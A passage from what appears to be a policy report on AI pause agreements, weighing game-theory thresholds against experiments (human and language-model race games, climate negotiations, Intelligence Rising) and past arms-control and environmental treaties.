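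They also anticipate a country that joins, builds a chip industry with the members' help and then leaves. Both the United States and China would therefore have to approve any transfer of manufacturing equipment, even to a member. Growth in computing power shortens Gan's response window, so the coalition could also limit annual chip production to slow that growth.

For countries that still refuse, the draft starts with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a dangerous AI project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Only members promise not to treat such an action as aggression, so a non-member with nuclear weapons could retaliate. The threat is therefore least useful against strong non-members, which matter most.

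Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the danger. But in the three-player table, C prefers a joint pause only if it puts the risk of advancing alone above 46 percent. A government that put the risk at 10 percent, a level Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, would still need chip controls or some other inducement to join.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. The draft's commentary suggests following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan has taken on the duties of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a formal member. It declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

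The draft gives other members little protection against the two leaders. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and all of its active decisions require consensus, including approval of a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Either leader could therefore block an inspection of itself, and together they could block one that a third country had requested. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the two leaders, while other members would see only what the council chose to share.

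A third member would most need an inspection if the United States and China ran a joint project. Adding that member to the council would give it information and a vote, but the consensus rule would also let it block inspections of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these visits, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote to stop it.

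## Checking the models against experiments and past treaties

The models' thresholds depend on assumed payoffs and on players responding to them as the theory predicts. Experiments can test the second assumption, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and observes what people do. Treaties show how governments behaved when far more was at stake, but nobody knows exactly what payoffs those governments perceived.

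### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine.

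The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned small amounts in each round: 1 unit each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one. Each player had a private risk of a setback, equal to the share of their moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who was unsafe half the time under the 60 percent maximum had a risk of 30 percent. The risk applied only to a player who won or tied, and a setback wiped out everything that player had earned in the race.

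The maximum risk determines what kind of game the players are in. The table shows the average payoffs for players who always play safe or always play unsafe (own calculations).

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 109.4 | Race that both prefer |
| 60% | 59.0 | 27.2 | 48.6 | Trust dilemma |
| 90% | 59.0 | 6.8 | 12.2 | Trust dilemma |

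A safe player with an unsafe rival gets 5.4 at every risk level. At 60 percent risk, a player should therefore be safe only if at least 68 percent confident that the rival will be safe too. At 90 percent risk, 3 percent confidence is enough. A more detailed evolutionary model, in which players can also copy their rival's last move, also predicts a sharp drop in unsafe play between these two levels. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model predicts 99.2 percent unsafe moves at the lowest risk level, 98.0 percent at the middle level and 1.9 percent at the highest.

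The 338 participants, in 172 pairs, behaved very differently. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe move 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent conditions, a comparison they had registered in advance. A separate test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

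The higher figure at 10 percent is weaker evidence that risk matters than it looks. The researchers added that treatment later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. Once the analysis adjusts for participants' backgrounds, the difference is no longer statistically clear.

The results fit the theory of conditional restraint better. When a player's own last move had been safe and the race was level, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. In another regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to 1.3 and is just short of statistical significance (both figures are converted from the published coefficients). Some of the apparent copying of the rival may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks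 anyway.

The paper's title overstates its evidence about falling behind. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move after a round in which both had been safe, but this result is barely statistically significant, and only in an analysis that accounts for the first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being behind was instead associated with a lower chance of choosing the unsafe move again.

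Players saw each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk, which amounts to perfect monitoring, but they could not exchange messages, make promises or agreements, or impose penalties. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments and coordinated slowdowns to future work. The experiment also has no shared catastrophe, because a reckless winner loses only their own earnings. It tests how people race without an agreement, and suggests that many will not slow down just because the danger to themselves increases.

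### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, again with no way to communicate. The table compares five of these models with the human players and the evolutionary model. The risk columns show the percentage of unsafe moves, and the last column shows the change in percentage points from the lowest risk to the highest, calculated for this report. Each language-model figure comes from only ten races.

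| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 | −97.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 | −21.2 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 | +2.2 |

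The three Gemini models played safe more often as the risk rose, though the change was far smaller than the theory predicts. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested separately, played unsafe nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of unsafe moves was 33 percent, which suggests that it mostly played safe at the middle level too. If so, it played unsafe only where both companies do better by racing.

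The study also covers races with three to five companies. A third company matters in theory because companies that all play safe must split the prize three ways. At 60 percent risk, three safe companies get 36.3 each, a lone unsafe company gets 46.2, and three unsafe companies get 18.1 each. Being unsafe is the better choice whatever the others do, so the two-player trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 and 90 percent, the type of game stays the same, according to this report's own arithmetic, which again assumes that companies never change their behaviour. Adding a third company should therefore increase unsafe play most at 60 percent.

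The models' behavior did not follow that pattern. At 60 percent risk, GPT-5.4-nano's share of unsafe moves rose from 50 percent with two companies to 84 percent with three, but it also rose by more than 25 points at the other two risk levels. GPT-5-nano's share at 60 percent risk rose only from 15 to 18 percent. Adding a fourth and fifth company produced no steady trend in either model. The two-player and three-player races came from separate runs with different prompts, so even GPT-5.4-nano's large increase may have causes other than the third company. Pham and colleagues tested only these two small models in the larger races and treat the results as exploratory.

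A language model can also return a valid move without understanding the race. In a comprehension test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The researchers did not give this test to the models in the table.

When the instructions described a company's executive as risk-loving instead of risk-averse, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. Because small changes in wording had such large effects, these results are a poor guide to how a government or company would behave. They are more relevant to what might happen if someone delegated decisions in a race to a language model, since the wording of its instructions could matter more than the payoffs.

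### Promising to match the lowest offer

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tests reciprocal commitments in an experiment on climate negotiations. People in groups of four could invest money in a joint project. Each person did best by investing nothing, but all were better off if everyone invested. Group members had different amounts of money and different benefits from the project. They first decided whether to join a negotiation, then made proposals, and finally could commit themselves.

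The researchers compared three ways of negotiating. With individual commitments, each participant promised an amount for themselves, much as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. With a complex commitment, the participants had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them. With a uniform commitment, each proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all. The results below are for the 212 people whose commitments the experiment enforced. The last two rows are percentages of the best possible level for the group.

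| | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average investment | 45% | 48% | 83% |

The uniform commitment works like the conditional pause in Gan's table. Raising an offer is safe because nobody has to give more than the least generous participant. If that participant raises its offer, everybody's contribution rises. When all four people joined, they committed to 96 percent of the best level, close to the full efficiency that theory predicts. Complex agreements achieved 87 percent when people concluded one, but 57 percent of those negotiations failed.

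In the other cases, people cooperated more than the theory predicted. It predicted that they would promise nothing individually and invest nothing under any unenforced agreement. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* makes the same prediction for countries that match each other's cuts, where promises that countries are free to break should have no effect. In the experiment, many people kept unenforceable promises, and the uniform commitment still worked best. Enforcement also improved the uniform commitment more than it improved the other two.

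For an AI agreement, this favours a single limit that applies to everyone, such as a maximum size for training runs, over separate national allowances. But 82 percent participation is less reassuring in a race than in a climate experiment, where a missing contributor only makes the project smaller. In the three-player AI table, if one country stays out, the other two lose the whole gain. If each of three countries joined independently with a probability of 82 percent, all three would join only 55 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

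The experiment also leaves out political pressures. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* reports that participants negotiated through computers without meeting, and that nobody mentioned the climate. They had no voters to answer to, and no participant could gain power over the others by cheating.

Another laboratory study supports the warning against unconditional pauses. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* let some players make agreements among themselves before the whole group negotiated. These commitments did not necessarily increase cooperation. Players with high and low emissions also tended to exploit each other, demanding to keep more of their own emissions when the other side offered larger cuts. Gan's table predicts similar exploitation when one country promises to pause whatever its rival does.

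### Agreements in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise that comes closer to AI politics. Two teams play the United States and China, and two more play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses policies and research projects, some in secret. Play continues until a team builds AI capable of transforming society or the game ends in some other way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

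Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated. Agreements that players negotiated hastily near the end of a game also tended to fail. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety, and no team took it.

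These observations fit the predictions that secret breakouts are tempting and that cooperation unravels near a known end. But they are weak evidence, because the same three people designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered the stories. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and give no exact count of agreements or breaches. Asking players in secret whether they want to cheat also suggests the idea to them. The game rewards players for winning, and once it ends they have no future cooperation to lose.

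At least one player cheated in most agreements, but this can happen even when most players comply. If four parties decide independently and each has a 16 percent chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in about half of all agreements (own arithmetic). Intelligence Rising is more useful for suggesting how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often that would happen.

### When compliance is easy

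Historical treaties pose a different problem, because a high rate of compliance may only show that a treaty required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give this warning in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have behaved without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

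In Gan's game, two countries would comply perfectly with a cap so high that neither ever reached it, but they would gain nothing from it. As in the staged example, if a treaty has a tenth of the stakes of a full pause, a tenth of the penalty is enough to deter cheating. Decades of compliance with the smaller treaty would therefore not show that the penalty for breaking a full pause was high enough.

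Existing treaties are also a biased sample, because governments rarely sign agreements they expect to fail. Coe and Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare suggests the bias is large. The cases below all required real changes from at least some members, but each lacks important features of an AI race.

| Treaty | Could one breach win everything? | Would a race endanger all sides? | How easily could a member cheat in secret? |
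|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | No | Only through war | Hard for whole battleships, easier for their exact weight |
| INF and START | No, both sides kept large arsenals | Yes, through nuclear war | Hard while inspections continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlikely | Yes, disease can spread | Easy |
| Montreal Protocol | No | Yes, through damage to the ozone layer | Possible for several years |

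### Washington: three powers and a fixed ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a test case for whether an agreement among three rivals survives when one wants better terms. Britain, the United States and Japan were the leading naval powers, and France and Italy also signed. The treaty limited the total weight of battleships and similar capital ships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The treaty substantially constrained its members, who scrapped ships and largely stopped building new battleships for ten years.

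The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number. The powers soon competed to build cruisers just within those limits. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on limits for smaller warships until 1930. An AI treaty that capped only the largest training runs could similarly shift talent and computing power into smaller runs or better algorithms.

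Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. Under the treaty's terms, one member's departure ended it for all members at the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan each began new battleships in 1937. This fits the prediction that the remaining members will restart when one leaves openly. It also shows that the prospect of their restarting may not be enough to keep a member in.

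The three-player AI table helps explain why. With the Washington ratio, the third country's share of control falls from 33 to 23 percent, and its payoff from joint restraint falls from 1.9 to 1.53. If a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, that country should leave only if it expects to win more than 72 percent of control. That threshold would fall to 40 percent if racing added no danger beyond the 10 percent that remains under restraint, and to 23 percent if racing also cost no more than pausing (own arithmetic). A naval race had no equivalent of losing control of AI, so Japan had less reason to stay than an AI power might have. National pride and the military's growing influence in Japanese politics also mattered, but the model leaves out both.

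The Washington Naval Treaty survived as long as it did without inspectors partly because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Once a country has the chips, training an AI model doesn't take years, and the model isn't hard to hide.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In Gan's table, a country that pauses unconditionally gives its rival a reason to advance. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, then banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

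The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, much of it under cover of civilian research. In 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected this, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. Much clearer evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

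In Gan's terms, the outbreak was a suspicious reading that never became a usable finding. The case supports the emphasis on access rights and whistleblowers. It is also the closest of the four to AI in one respect, because laboratories, like data centres, can be used for both civilian and forbidden work.

A cheater could gain less under the Biological Weapons Convention than in an AI race. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Soviet cheating did not leave it at the Soviets' mercy. Most other members also appear to have complied without inspectors, probably because they saw little use for biological weapons. For them, pausing was close to a dominant strategy, so their compliance is weak evidence of how a country with a strong reason to cheat would behave.

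### INF and START: finding a breach in time

The best historical match for Gan's response window is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The American negotiator Paul Nitze described almost the same test as Gan's when he told senators that verification was effective if it revealed a militarily significant breach early enough for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it.

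The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors permanently monitored one missile factory in each country. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. Frequent inspections like these can deter cheating even if almost every visit finds nothing. In Gan's baseline, a 32 percent chance of exposing a breach is enough to deter cheating, and 20 visits would together reach it if each had a 1.9 percent chance. With ten visits, each would need a 3.8 percent chance (own arithmetic).

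The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. This five-year delay did not decide the contest between them, because both still had thousands of nuclear weapons and one new type of missile could not disarm either side. In an AI pause with a 12-month window, a delay that long could decide the race.

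The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, combined inspections with stages. It took effect in 1994 and required the two sides to reduce their long-range nuclear forces in three steps, after three, five and seven years. Both met the final deadline in 2001. This is consistent with the theory that small steps and working checks help an agreement last. But the end of the Cold War had also made the two sides less keen to keep so many weapons, so the cuts may have been less deep, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, than their size implies.

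Gan's agreement clock did not apply to either treaty. A country that pauses AI development but keeps adding chips comes closer to a sudden breakout each year, and keeping to missile limits has no such effect.

### Montreal: staged cuts and pressure on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a test of whether trade measures can bring outsiders into an agreement. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version froze consumption at its 1986 level, then required cuts of 20 percent and later 50 percent from that level. Later amendments turned these cuts into a complete phase-out. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had joined.

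Members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out would lose export markets. Poorer countries that joined got longer deadlines and, from the early 1990s, money to help them switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, far more than the three members that the simplest coalition model allows. This supports using chip exports both to reward members and to penalize outsiders.

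The Montreal Protocol was much easier to agree on than an AI pause would be. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports an American government estimate that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would bring the United States a net benefit of about $1.35 trillion if it acted alone, and about $3.55 trillion if others joined. The United States, the largest consumer of these chemicals, therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, whereas a country that stops building advanced AI has no equally powerful replacement.

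Even the Montreal Protocol had a serious breach. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) used atmospheric measurements to show that emissions of this banned chemical had been rising since about 2012. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The ozone layer could tolerate a delay of about six years, but a follower in Gan's baseline needs only one year to overtake a paused leader. Illegal AI training also leaves nothing in the air for other countries to measure.
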